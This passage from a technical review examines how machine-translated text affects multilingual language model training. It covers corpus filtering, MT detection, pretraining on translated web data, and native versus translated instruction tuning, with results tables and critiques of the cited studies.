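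Bot-written Wikipedia articles are a separate problem, since bots can fill in templates without translating anything. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) cites estimates that bots wrote 99% of the articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and 68% of those in Swedish. Near-duplicate removal deletes many of these articles because they repeat the same wording, but it would miss a machine-translated article that appears only once in the language.

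### Filtering web corpora

The easiest filters to run use information about the website. Corpus builders can remove pages with traces of translation plug-ins, drop sites that appear in dozens of languages, and check the edit history of Wikipedia articles. They need to make exceptions for sites such as government portals.

Thompson and colleagues also suggest filtering individual sentences by multi-way parallelism. This requires matching sentences across many languages, and it doesn't identify which one is the original. Applied to English, the filter would delete the boat owner's six tips along with their translations, which may be acceptable, but it would also delete well-written pages that had been widely translated. It is better suited to low-resource languages, where a highly parallel sentence is more likely to be a translation.

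Better language detection removes mislabelled pages, but it doesn't identify machine translation. Data Science for Social Impact kept only pages that two detectors assigned to the same African language, which left 109,062 of 892,000 shortlisted pages. A page machine-translated into correct Hausa can pass this filter because it is in Hausa.

The remaining option is to judge the text itself, which becomes harder as translation improves. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish human translations from the output of four open MT systems. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on human and on machine translations) was 51 to 71% on single English sentences, where guessing gives 50%, and 66 to 86% on passages of up to 300 tokens.

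The classifiers had partly learned to recognise particular systems. On passages of EU legislation in English, one classifier detected 94% of translations from the four systems in its training data, but only 85% of those from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its balanced accuracy was 80%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 30% of the human translations. A filter with that error rate would remove a lot of good text from a language that has little of it.

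Prompting a general language model worked less well. Without examples, the same three commercial models caught only 14 to 30% of the English machine translations. When Yemanberhan and colleagues added examples and pooled all the languages, the models caught about 46% of the translations with low COMET scores but only about 16% of those with high scores. Newer models may detect MT better, but they will probably translate better too. The human texts in these tests were also translations, so MT may be easier to distinguish from text originally written in the language.

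Website-level clues can reveal machine translation even when the text is fluent, as when a site publishes the same content in thirty languages. A single fluent translation on a site with otherwise untranslated pages is harder to detect because it has neither grammatical errors nor many language editions. How much effort to spend finding such pages depends partly on how training on translated text affects a model.

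For some languages, removing the bad text leaves too little. Katz and colleagues therefore built a new Yiddish corpus of 915 million words, about three times as many as mC4 has under its Yiddish label. Nearly four-fifths of the words come from scanned books, most of them from the last hundred years.

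## Pretraining on text translated on purpose

Some developers filter machine translation out of their web crawls, while others deliberately produce more of it. They can choose good English pages and a recent translation system, so their text should be better than most of the unchecked machine translation on the web. But a model trained on it still learns Swahili or Tamil from text that no speaker of the language wrote. Several teams have trained models on such text to find out how much this matters.

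### An early comparison in Hindi and Gujarati

In *Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese*, Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024) made a fairly well-controlled comparison of native and translated training text, because both came from similar sources. They crawled and cleaned web pages in English, Hindi and Gujarati in the same way and translated English pages into the other two languages. They trained small models from scratch on either the translations or the native pages, with 85 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for Hindi and 28 million for Gujarati.

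They filtered the translations with another 28-million-parameter model, which they had trained only on native text. They used it to compute the perplexity of each translated document and discarded the documents that it predicted badly. For a text of N tokens, w₁ to w_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token after reading the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20.

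The table shows average accuracy on tasks such as classifying news and reviews. The results come from an earlier version of the work, *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data* (2024).

| Training text | Hindi | Gujarati |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native | 77.60% | 79.95% |
| Translated, unfiltered | 74.26% | 77.65% |
| Translated, filtered | 76.63% | 79.55% |
| Translated, filtered, plus 10% native | 77.52% | 80.23% |

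Filtering recovered most of the loss, and adding a little native text recovered nearly all the rest. However, the models in the last row trained for 10% longer than the native ones, so some of their gain may come from the extra training.

Performance on grammar was harder to recover. Doshi and colleagues also translated Hindi pages into English and tested the resulting models on CoLA, in which a model judges whether English sentences are grammatical. The model trained on native English scored 40.3, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The model trained on filtered translations scored 34.0, and adding native text raised this to only 35.8. On the other English tasks, the model trained on filtered translations was only about 1 to 3 points behind.

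### The TransWebEdu corpus

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, worked at a much larger scale. They translated about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages selected for their educational value, into Arabic, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Welsh. They translated one sentence at a time and chose a fairly small version of NLLB to see how rough a translation could be and still be useful. The resulting dataset, TransWebEdu, has 1.7 trillion tokens, including the English originals.

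They then trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 1.5 trillion of these tokens, or roughly 150 billion per language. The table compares its average accuracy on tests of reasoning and understanding with that of three other models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | French | Indonesian | Swahili | Welsh | All nine languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
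| Llama 3.2 | 1.3 billion | 9 trillion | 44.1 | 44.7 | 38.3 | 31.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 48.7 | 46.2 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 42.3 |
| Gemma | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 48.3 | 40.2 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| TransWebLLM | 1.3 billion | 1.5 trillion | 46.1 | 47.5 | 44.4 | 38.7 | 43.8 |

TransWebLLM matched Gemma, which is twice its size, and beat Qwen2.5, which had trained on twelve times as many tokens. Its lead was largest in Swahili and Welsh. The result is less surprising than these totals make it look, because probably few of the other models' training tokens were in Swahili or Welsh. TransWebLLM may well have trained on more text in those languages than any of the other models.

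French is a better test of efficiency. CroissantLLM, a French–English model the same size as TransWebLLM, was trained on 3 trillion tokens, half of them French. It scored 45.7 in French, slightly below TransWebLLM, which was trained on about a tenth as much French, nearly all of it translated.

### Translated tests and tests written in the language

Every non-English test behind those averages is a translation or adaptation of an English one. These tests include XNLI, school science questions, and stories for which the model has to pick the right ending. A model trained on translated English may have an advantage on them because its training text resembles the questions in wording, which mattered a great deal in XNLI, and in subject matter.

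There is some evidence that translated training data overlaps with benchmarks in subject or wording. Idahl and colleagues took questions from standard multilingual benchmarks and searched their own translated corpus and a native one for the documents with the most similar embeddings. For most benchmarks, more of the nearest documents were translations. They point out that this doesn't prove the overlap raises scores.

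Wang and colleagues also used a few tests that people had written in the language being tested. Two cover French grammar and vocabulary. Another, COPAL-ID, asks about causes and effects in everyday Indonesian situations. Indonesian speakers wrote it from scratch to reflect local culture. TransWebLLM scored lowest of the models they tried on both the French tests and COPAL-ID. Its 48.8% on COPAL-ID was no better than guessing between two answers.

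The team then continued training on about 90 billion more tokens, half of them from ordinary web pages. They divided the web text equally among the ten languages, so each got only about 4.5 billion tokens of it.

| Test | TransWebLLM | After continued training | Best other model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French, translated or adapted tests | 46.1 | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| French grammar and vocabulary | 65.1 | 74.8 | 79.4 |
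| Indonesian, translated or adapted tests | 47.5 | 49.8 | 49.4 |
| COPAL-ID | 48.8 | 57.6 | 62.6 |

The web text raised scores by 9 or 10 points on tests originally written in French or Indonesian, but by only 1 or 2 points on translated tests. So the translated tests had mostly failed to measure what TransWebLLM lacked.

It may have lacked a range of topics rather than native wording, since FineWeb-Edu consists of educational pages, while ordinary web pages also cover gossip, shopping and family life. A model trained on native French textbooks might have improved in the same way if given such pages. The added text was also not purely native, since the Indonesian part came from mC4, the crawl in which Katz and colleagues found so much translated Yiddish.

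TransWebLLM also did badly on a translated version of MMLU. It averaged 25.7% across nine languages, including English, and guessing would give 25%. Several other models of this size did little better. The average rose to 32.3% after training on the web text and another 60 billion tokens, which included multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from English web pages. The model may have already learned some of the relevant facts but been unable to use them in a multiple-choice format. But the new data also contained facts, so the experiment can't show whether the gain came from learning the format or from learning more facts.

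### Larger models in Indonesian and Tamil

A small model may be too limited to pick up the subtler patterns of translated text. A larger one could learn the language better from translations, or just reproduce their flaws more closely. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) tested this using GPT-2, an early language model design from OpenAI, with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters.

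They translated English web pages and Wikipedia articles into Indonesian (2.9 billion tokens) and Tamil (4.8 billion tokens) and trained models on the translations. For comparison, they trained other models on 4.3 billion tokens of native Indonesian and 5 billion of native Tamil. They also trained the models built on translations further, using 1 billion tokens of native text for Indonesian and 2.5 billion for Tamil.

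The Tamil translations were probably poor. The translation system scored 38.7 out of 100 for Indonesian but only 4.6 for Tamil on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. BLEU tends to be low for languages like Tamil, which express a lot of grammar within each word, but 4.6 is still very low.

Larger models predicted native text better, even when trained only on translations. This suggests that they learned something about the language beyond the translator's quirks. The improvement from 355 to 774 million parameters was small, perhaps because there was too little text to train the largest model well.

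The researchers then tested grammar with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training text | Indonesian, 124M | 355M | 774M | Tamil, 124M | 355M | 774M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native only | 53.6 | 52.4 | 57.4 | 71.5 | 62.8 | 70.9 |
| Translated only | 47.6 | 50.5 | 49.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 62.8 |
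| Translated, then native | 52.9 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 72.8 |

Increasing model size did not help the models trained only on translations. The Indonesian ones scored at chance, and the Tamil ones got slightly worse. Models trained on native text did better in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the 355-million-parameter Tamil comparison, where the native model did surprisingly poorly, so differences of a few points in this table may not mean much.

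Continued training on native text raised grammar scores in all six cases, by 3 to 10 points. In three of them, the model then scored higher than the native-only model, although it had seen only a quarter as much native text in Indonesian and half as much in Tamil. It also predicted native text better than a model trained only on the same small amount of native text, and in Tamil it did better than models trained on all 5 billion native tokens. The Tamil models had seen more text in total (7.3 billion tokens), but a developer who has run out of native text would probably accept the extra training.

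Velasco and Roque also fine-tuned the models on four tasks. Every model scored close to chance on one of them, causal reasoning. The Indonesian results on the other three, for models with 774 million parameters, were as follows.

| Pretraining text | Sentiment | Inference | Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.0 | 37.1 | 41.0 |
| Native only | 63.7 | 56.6 | 54.7 |
| Translated only | 62.6 | 61.6 | 45.2 |
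| Translated, then native | 63.7 | 61.4 | 48.3 |

Pretraining on translations improved toxic comment recognition by only 4 points over no pretraining. Velasco and Roque attribute this to culture, since whether a comment is insulting depends on local words and customs that English web pages rarely mention. Continued training helped, but the model remained 6 points behind the native one.

The good inference scores warrant some caution because all the fine-tuning examples were machine translations from English, and a model pretrained on translated text may learn more easily from them. Velasco and Roque acknowledge that the pattern might change with native fine-tuning data.

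### Simplifying the English first

Short, plain sentences are easier to translate, so simplifying the English first might reduce errors. Velasco and Roque also tried this, using Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to rewrite the English text before translation. In their example, a sentence of more than twenty words about staying relaxed became "Staying calm helps you face challenges more clearly and find better solutions."

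Simplifying the English before translating it made the models worse at predicting native text at every size and in both languages. The researchers attribute this to lost variety, since the simplified English contained 9.6 million different words, compared with 12.7 million in the original. Translation already tends to reduce variety, and simplifying first reduces it further.

The harm is less clear on other measures. After continued training on native text, the simplified versions had better grammar scores than the unsimplified ones in three of six cases, and one simplified version had the highest Tamil score, 76.0%. The rewriting also lost some content. For example, it turned one passage of keyboard instructions into a note about how to format the output. The worse predictions may therefore be due partly to missing information and not only to plainer language. Still, simplification takes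 extra computation, and these results give little reason to use it.

### English translated from 24 languages

In all these experiments, the translated text could be worse for several reasons at once, and tests in the smaller languages are often too limited to distinguish them. Kunz reversed the direction and trained on text translated into English. An English model trained on translations is easier to examine because English has detailed grammar tests and plenty of native text.

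The text came from FineTranslations, which Hugging Face made by translating the non-English pages of FineWeb2 into English with Google's Gemma-3-27B. The dataset contains more than a trillion tokens and covers over 500 languages, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026). Kunz picked 24 source languages, from Swedish to Zulu, and trained separate 125-million-parameter models on the English translated from each. One set of models trained on 100 megabytes of text each and another on 1 gigabyte, although five of the languages had too little text to fill a gigabyte. The baseline models trained on native English from FineWeb.

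All the models used the same tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), so their perplexities are comparable. Kunz tested grammar with BLiMP, a large set of English sentence pairs that works like the Indonesian and Tamil tests. For example, a model should prefer "the keys to the drawer are missing" to "the keys to the drawer is missing". The table shows results at 1 gigabyte for native English and four of the sources.

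| Source of the English text | Perplexity, native web text | Perplexity, news | Perplexity, travel guides | BLiMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native | 15.25 | 11.75 | 15.62 | 75.44% |
| Swedish | 20.96 | 14.21 | 17.10 | 74.37% |
| Maltese | 21.34 | 13.44 | 16.87 | 71.84% |
| Tamil | 25.19 | 14.09 | 21.43 | 73.49% |
| Javanese | 24.68 | 15.40 | 19.08 | 68.95% |

No translated source matched native English on any of these measures. Swedish came closest on web text and on grammar, where it was about 1 point behind on BLiMP.

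The web text figures overstate the gap because the native baseline was trained on FineWeb, and the test text also came from FineWeb. The Swedish-source model's perplexity was 37% higher than the baseline's on this text. On text from other sources, it was 21% higher for news and 9% higher for travel guides, so the true disadvantage is probably closer to 9 to 21%.

At 100 megabytes, models trained on English translated from Swedish (67.67%), Tamil (67.54%) and Northern Sámi (67.26%) scored slightly higher on BLiMP than the model trained on native English (67.14%). This probably doesn't mean that translations teach grammar better. With so little text, all 25 models scored between 63 and 68%, and none of the properties that Kunz examined in the languages or their corpora clearly explained the order. The advantage of native text appeared only when the models had enough text to learn more grammar.

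### Why the source language matters

Kunz looked for properties of the source languages and their translations that correlated with better models. A correlation (r) of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Lower perplexity is better, so a negative correlation with perplexity means that models tended to be better when the property had a higher value.

A varied vocabulary mattered when there was little text. In 100 megabytes, native English had about 836,000 different words, while the translations had between 351,000 and 611,000. At that size, sources with a more varied vocabulary gave lower perplexity on the news, travel and textbook passages (r = −0.56). At 1 gigabyte, this relationship had disappeared (r = 0.06). The loss of the smallest languages at 1 gigabyte doesn't fully explain the change, since Kunz still found the relationship at 100 megabytes after removing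 them. A likely reason is that even repetitive text contains most of the useful words once there is enough of it.

Translation quality was the best predictor of perplexity at both sizes. Kunz measured how well Gemma translated a separate set of texts from each language into English, and the correlation with perplexity was about −0.85. But translation quality had little relationship with grammar scores.

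For grammar, the structure of the source language seemed to matter more. At 1 gigabyte, models did better on BLiMP when the source language's sentence structure was closer to that of English (r = 0.61). The correlation was stronger for subject-verb agreement (r = 0.74). This fits the idea that the source language interferes with the translation. A translator working from Swedish can keep much of the original sentence structure and still produce ordinary English, whereas structures copied from a more distant language are more likely to sound foreign.

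Tamil and Telugu are clear exceptions, however. They are very different from English but had the second and fourth highest BLiMP scores among the translated sources. Similarity may be a useful guide when a developer can choose between source languages, but it's far from decisive.

The source languages also left recognisable traces in the translations. A model trained on translations from one language was somewhat better at predicting translations from languages with similar grammar. Koppel and Ordan had found such "dialects" in human translations, and Kunz shows that a model can learn them from machine translations.

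Some of these differences may come from the text's content rather than its translation, since Swedish and Telugu websites discuss different things. In 10 megabytes of text, a name detector found about 46,000 names of people in the English translated from Telugu and 25,000 in native English. A model could therefore have high perplexity on native English because its training data covered different people and places. Round-trip translation of native English would have kept the content the same, but Kunz used existing translations, so the effects of content and wording are not separated.

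Kunz regards translation into English as close to a best case, because MT systems usually translate better into English than into smaller languages. The models were also very small, and larger ones might either overcome these effects or reproduce them more faithfully.

### Source quality and the cost of translation

Experimental results seem to conflict on whether translated text is better or worse than native text. The largest experiment gives the most favourable result for translated text. Idahl and colleagues trained models with about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, taken from either their translated corpus, MultiSynt/MT, or HPLT 2.0, a native web collection. On standard benchmarks in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the model trained on translations reached the native model's final score after 28 billion tokens and finished with a score about 15% higher.

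Doshi and colleagues, by contrast, had found native text slightly better. Much of the difference between the two results probably comes from the source text. Doshi and colleagues had collected English and Indian-language pages in the same way, so translation was the main thing that changed. Idahl and colleagues compared translations of the highest-rated English pages with a more ordinary native crawl, and they acknowledge that the better source could account for their whole gain.

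If so, translation does a little harm, and good English text can more than make up for it when native text is scarce or mediocre. The studies also differ in language, model size and translator, so this explanation is only likely. A direct test would compare translated English with native text that had passed an equally strict filter, though for many languages very little native text would pass.

The gain also depends on what is tested. Idahl and colleagues trained additional models for Norwegian and evaluated them on tests created for that language. The models trained on native text were better throughout training at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. The models trained on translations were ahead late in training on Norwegian adaptations of two English tests of common sense and science. So translated text seems to add knowledge, but mostly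 the kind found on English websites.

The choice of translator likewise affected fluency more than benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues retranslated part of their corpus with Mistral-7B, a general language model that could use more context than NLLB. Models trained on the two versions had nearly the same average score in four languages, 46.7 for Mistral and 47.2 for NLLB. Idahl and colleagues also found no real difference between three translation systems on Swedish benchmarks. But when they had a language model compare sentences written by the trained models, it rated the models trained on better translations as more fluent. This agrees with Kunz's finding that translation quality predicts perplexity. Multiple-choice tests mostly measure whether a model can pick the right answer, which it can do even after training on clumsy text.

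The same automatic comparison showed no loss of fluency relative to models trained on native text. Human raters, however, preferred the native model more often in every language except Norwegian, out of six tested. They made only 482 judgements, half of them for Swedish.

In practice, then, most developers have to decide how to combine translated and native text. Training on translations first and native text afterwards worked in every experiment that tried it, even with only a tenth as much native text as translated text. It didn't fix every problem, as the CoLA and toxicity results show. Nor did anyone establish how much native text is enough, or whether mixing it in from the start would work as well.

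These models are also small by current standards, although Doshi and colleagues continued training two larger existing models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, and also found translated text competitive with native text. The bigger gap in the evidence concerns the smallest languages. MultiSynt/MT has 182 times as much Maltese as the largest comparable native collection, but Idahl and colleagues have not tested whether training on it produces a good Maltese model.

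## Native and translated instruction data compared

Instruction tuning uses far fewer examples than pretraining, so flaws in those examples might matter less. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", proposed in 2023, a strong model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and instruction tuning mostly teaches it what a good response looks like. If so, a clumsily translated example could work almost as well as a native one. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2024 and knew of no earlier systematic comparison.

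Translated tests can favour models trained on translations, as they may have done in the pretraining experiments, so Chen and colleagues varied the training data and the tests separately. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, describe the same problem with tests in Hebrew, where both existing natural language inference benchmarks came from English.

### Translated instruction sets

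Many translated instruction sets are based on Alpaca, about 52,000 English examples generated by a language model. *EuroAlpaca* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) describes three of them. Okapi is a ChatGPT translation of Alpaca into 26 languages. MITS contains a version of Alpaca and a second English set, Dolly, both translated into 132 languages with Google's translation service. In Bactrian-X, only the instructions are translated. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses directly in each target language, so the model does not learn to imitate translated text. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same method for Japanese, with DeepL translating the instructions and two open models writing the responses.

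Translating an instruction can also break the task. If the task is to correct a grammatical mistake, the translator may correct it first. Two words that rhyme in English probably won't rhyme in Finnish. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, "Translate this sentence to English" became an instruction to translate the sentence into Basque. The researchers considered the change harmless because the new instruction still suited the task as a whole.

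Sant and colleagues used Gemma 4 to sort 51,760 Alpaca examples by how they could be translated. It classified 54.0% as translatable in full, 24.6% as needing some part left unchanged, such as program code or a fixed set of labels, and 21.4% as needing to be rebuilt in the target language. These shares are a model's estimates, but they suggest that translating every example the same way damages a large part of such a dataset.

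### The design of the 2024 experiment

Chen and colleagues took their native data from the Aya project, whose volunteers had written 3,854 examples in Spanish, 423 in Russian and 3,944 in Chinese. For each language, they drew an equal number of Aya's English examples and translated each one twice, once with Google Translate and once with Command R, a language model from Cohere.

They then tuned eight base models (pretrained models with no instruction tuning). These were Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Gemma with 2 and 7 billion, and five sizes of Qwen1.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion. In the main experiment, each run used one language and one version of the data.

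Three of the tests were native. For TyDi QA, Russian speakers wrote questions about articles they had been shown. CMMLU and C-Eval are collections of Chinese multiple-choice questions. The other tests were translated from English. People translated XQuAD, in which models answer questions from a passage, and MGSM, a set of school maths problems. ChatGPT translated MMLU. The models also answered 50 native and 50 translated open-ended questions in each language, and two LLM judges scored the answers.

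The native and translated training sets differ in language quality, but they may also differ in topics, kinds of task and response length, because different volunteers wrote the originals. Any of these differences could cause a gap in results between the two sets.

### Different tests, different conclusions

The table shows the scores of Qwen1.5-14B, the largest model. The last three rows are averages over Spanish, Russian and Chinese.

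| Test | Origin of the test | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMMLU | Native Chinese | 78.2 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| TyDi QA | Native Russian | 34.4 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| XQuAD, exact match | Human translation | 36.5 | 28.5 | 26.4 |
| MGSM | Human translation | 52.8 | 49.1 | 52.1 |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 58.3 | 56.3 | 56.1 |

All eight models scored highest on CMMLU and XQuAD when trained on native data. On TyDi QA, native data led to higher scores than Google's translations for all eight models, but higher scores than Command R's translations for only five. MGSM showed no consistent gap. Gemma 7B, for example, scored 32.5% after training on native data and 33.6% or 36.8% after training on translated data. Gaps on translated MMLU were small and went in both directions. A developer who tested only on MGSM and translated MMLU could reasonably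 have concluded that translated instructions were as good as native ones.

XQuAD is unusual because it is a translated test with a large gap. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires the model to write an answer instead of choosing one. That can't be the whole explanation, because MGSM also requires the model to write out a solution. Exact matching, which could penalise a correct answer surrounded by extra words, isn't the main cause either. Under a more lenient score that accepts any output containing the answer, Qwen1.5-14B scored 58.1% after training on native data and only 42.4% or 46.1% after training on translated data.

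Chen and colleagues also suggest that the difference becomes more visible as models improve, since a weak model fails most questions whatever its training. They defined the gap as

ΔS = S(native) − ½ [S(Command R) + S(Google)],

where S is the score after each kind of training, and correlated it with S(native). The correlation was strong for XQuAD and open-ended questions and weak for the native tests. However, S(native) appears on both sides of this comparison. A run that happens to score high after native training also gets a larger gap, so some positive correlation would appear by chance alone.

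The open-ended results are harder to interpret. Each answer received 1 to 5 points, so the total for 50 questions lies between 50 and 250. These are the averages for Qwen1.5-14B:

| Questions | Judge | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translated | GPT-4-Turbo | 204.2 | 152.7 | 140.0 |
| Translated | Command R+ | 170.3 | 161.3 | 162.0 |
| Native | GPT-4-Turbo | 182.3 | 205.5 | 188.8 |
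| Native | Command R+ | 167.7 | 178.0 | 175.0 |

When GPT-4-Turbo judged answers to translated questions, every model did far better with native training data than with translated data. With native questions, this advantage disappeared, and for Qwen1.5-14B it reversed under both judges. If the main problem with translated training data were a lack of local knowledge, the gap should have been largest on questions that local people had asked. Chen and colleagues note that the judges may have been trained on translated data. Whatever the reason, a gap that depends this much on one judge and one set of questions is weak evidence about the training data.

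### The round-trip experiment

To find out why native data helped, Chen and colleagues translated the native Russian and Chinese examples into English and back. Models trained on this round-trip data should do worse than models trained on translated English examples if wording matters most, and better if content matters most.

The researchers ran this comparison only on CMMLU and TyDi QA. The averages below are calculated from their scores for Llama 2, Gemma 7B and the three largest Qwen models.

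| Test and translator | Native | Round trip | Translated from English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMMLU, Google | 59.4 | 58.6 | 56.2 |
| CMMLU, Command R | 59.4 | 58.1 | 56.5 |
| TyDi QA, Google | 31.0 | 29.4 | 27.1 |
| TyDi QA, Command R | 31.0 | 28.8 | 30.1 |

The first two columns differ in wording but not in content, while the last two differ in content. With Google, the change in wording lowered the CMMLU score by 0.8 points and the change in content lowered it by 2.5. With Command R, the two drops were nearly equal, at 1.4 and 1.6 points. Round-trip data led to higher scores than translated English data for all five models with both translators. Among the smaller models, Qwen1.5-0.5B was an exception, scoring 41.0% after Command R's round trip and 41.6% after its translation from English.

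The Russian results are less clear. With Google, round-trip data did better for four of the five models. With Command R, it did worse for three of the five, and the average was more than a point lower.

Chance could explain many of these differences. Chen and colleagues report a single score for each combination, and the Russian models were trained on only 423 examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, and got average scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That was a different kind of training on a different test, so the noise in the 2024 experiment may have been smaller. But a 2-point gap for one model is still weak evidence of a real difference. The CMMLU result is more convincing because all ten differences are in the same direction, although the models were trained on the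 same examples and so aren't fully independent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge probably does more harm than translation artifacts. Their results for Chinese support the view that content matters at least as much as wording. They don't show that knowledge is the important part of the content, because the native and English examples may also differ in task and style. Kunz (2025) cites the work in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* and presents the knowledge mismatch as a hypothesis, which seems right.

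### Lower learning rates and more languages

Since many developers can't avoid translated data, Chen and colleagues tried two ways to limit its harm. In one, they lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, to a hundredth of its original value. In the other, they trained on eight languages at once, with 241 examples in each, to keep the model from adapting too closely to one set of translations.

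| Model and test | Training | Native | Command R | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5-4B, CMMLU | Original | 65.3 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| | Lower learning rate | 66.0 | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| | Eight languages | 66.4 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, TyDi QA | Original | 37.0 | 34.2 | 27.2 |
| | Lower learning rate | 22.4 | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| | Eight languages | 37.0 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen1.5-14B, XQuAD | Original | 36.5 | 28.5 | 26.4 |
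| | Lower learning rate | 33.4 | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| | Eight languages | 45.6 | 30.8 | 32.2 |

Lowering the learning rate closed nearly every gap between native and translated data. On translated MMLU, the three versions of the data then gave averages within 0.3 points for every model. But the lower rate could also remove the benefit of training. On TyDi QA, it reduced Qwen1.5-7B's score by more than 14 points after training on native data and by 11 after training on the better translation. A developer who cared about Russian question answering would do better to keep the original rate and accept the gap.

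Multilingual training helped on CMMLU. On XQuAD it raised scores after every kind of instruction data, but widened Qwen1.5-14B's gap between native and translated data from 8–10 points to 13–15. On translated open-ended questions judged by GPT-4-Turbo, it eliminated Llama 2's gap by lowering the total after native data from 171.5 to 121.7, slightly below the totals after translated data.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these remedies can close the gap on structured tasks but not on generative ones. This is mostly right for multilingual training, but their detailed results contradict it for the lower learning rate, which shrinks the exact-match gap on XQuAD, a generative task, to at most 1 point for every model. They give no open-ended results at that rate, so its effect there is unknown.

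The results at the lower learning rate also provide some evidence about the cause of the gap. The three datasets lead to almost identical scores, presumably because such small steps barely change the model. If so, Qwen1.5-4B could already answer about 66% of CMMLU's questions before tuning. Ordinary training on native data left that score almost unchanged, while training on translated data reduced it to less than 60%. In that case, the model can't have scored higher with native data because it learned facts about China from it. More likely, training on translated data made the model worse at using what it already knew.

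A small instruction set can change how a model writes. In *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) report that fewer than 100 well-written e-mail instructions were enough to teach their Polish models several conventions, such as starting the line after "Dear Sir," with a lowercase letter. They contrast this with an e-mail in the style of GPT-4, which opens with a literal Polish version of "I hope this message finds you in good health." They did not run a controlled comparison with translated instructions, but their experience suggests that native examples may be most valuable for conventions like these, which multiple-choice tests don't measure.

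### Human and machine translations of a test

Chen and colleagues also compared ChatGPT's translation of MMLU with a professional human translation. In Spanish and Chinese, scores on the two versions usually differed by less than 1 point and never by more than 1.2. Qwen1.5-14B trained on native data, for instance, scored 58.1% on the machine-translated Spanish test and 57.8% on the human-translated one. Using the human translation would not have changed any conclusion about the training data.

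This is reassuring for languages that MT handles well, but it may not hold for others. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025) compares machine-translated tests of instruction following with versions in which people had checked and adapted the wording and cultural references. In Yoruba, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 7.1% higher on the adapted version. In Spanish, scores on the two versions differed by about a point when a model had to satisfy every constraint in a prompt, but by nearly 8 points when each constraint counted separately. Adapting a prompt changes its content as well as its wording, so not all of the difference comes from translation errors.

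Even a good machine translation can favour some models over others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested Greek maths with 250 questions translated by humans and 1,095 translated by a commercial language model. That model had also written the Greek solutions to the maths problems in their training data.

| Model | Human-translated questions | Machine-translated questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before Greek tuning | 95.6% | 90.7% |
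| After tuning on Greek reasoning | 93.6% | 95.3% |

The tuned model looks worse than the original on one test set and better on the other. The questions differ, but a difference in difficulty should affect both models roughly equally. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the tuned model had adapted to the translator's style of Greek. It couldn't have gained this advantage in the MMLU comparison, where ChatGPT translated the test but none of the training data. Checking for leaked test questions would not reveal the advantage, because the training data shared the test's style but not its questions.

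### Experiments since 2024

No later study seems to repeat the round-trip comparison with newer models. The closest is *The Art of Asking* (Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere, 2025), which revised the wording and content of translated instructions in separate steps. The team translated English prompts from real users into 12 European languages. Gemma 3 then rewrote the prompts to sound more natural and, in a further version, adapted them to local culture, for example by changing a question about Thanksgiving dishes into one about Christmas in Germany. Gemma 3 also wrote all the responses directly in the target language, and the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version.

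More natural wording barely affected accuracy on tests with fixed answers. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 53.1% on Global-MMLU, another translated version of MMLU, and from 56.2% to 56.5% on maths. On open-ended tasks, however, an LLM judge preferred the model trained on the more natural wording to the one trained on plain translations in 57.7% of comparisons on difficult user requests and 63.8% on creative writing. Cultural adaptation raised Global-MMLU accuracy further, to 57.9%.

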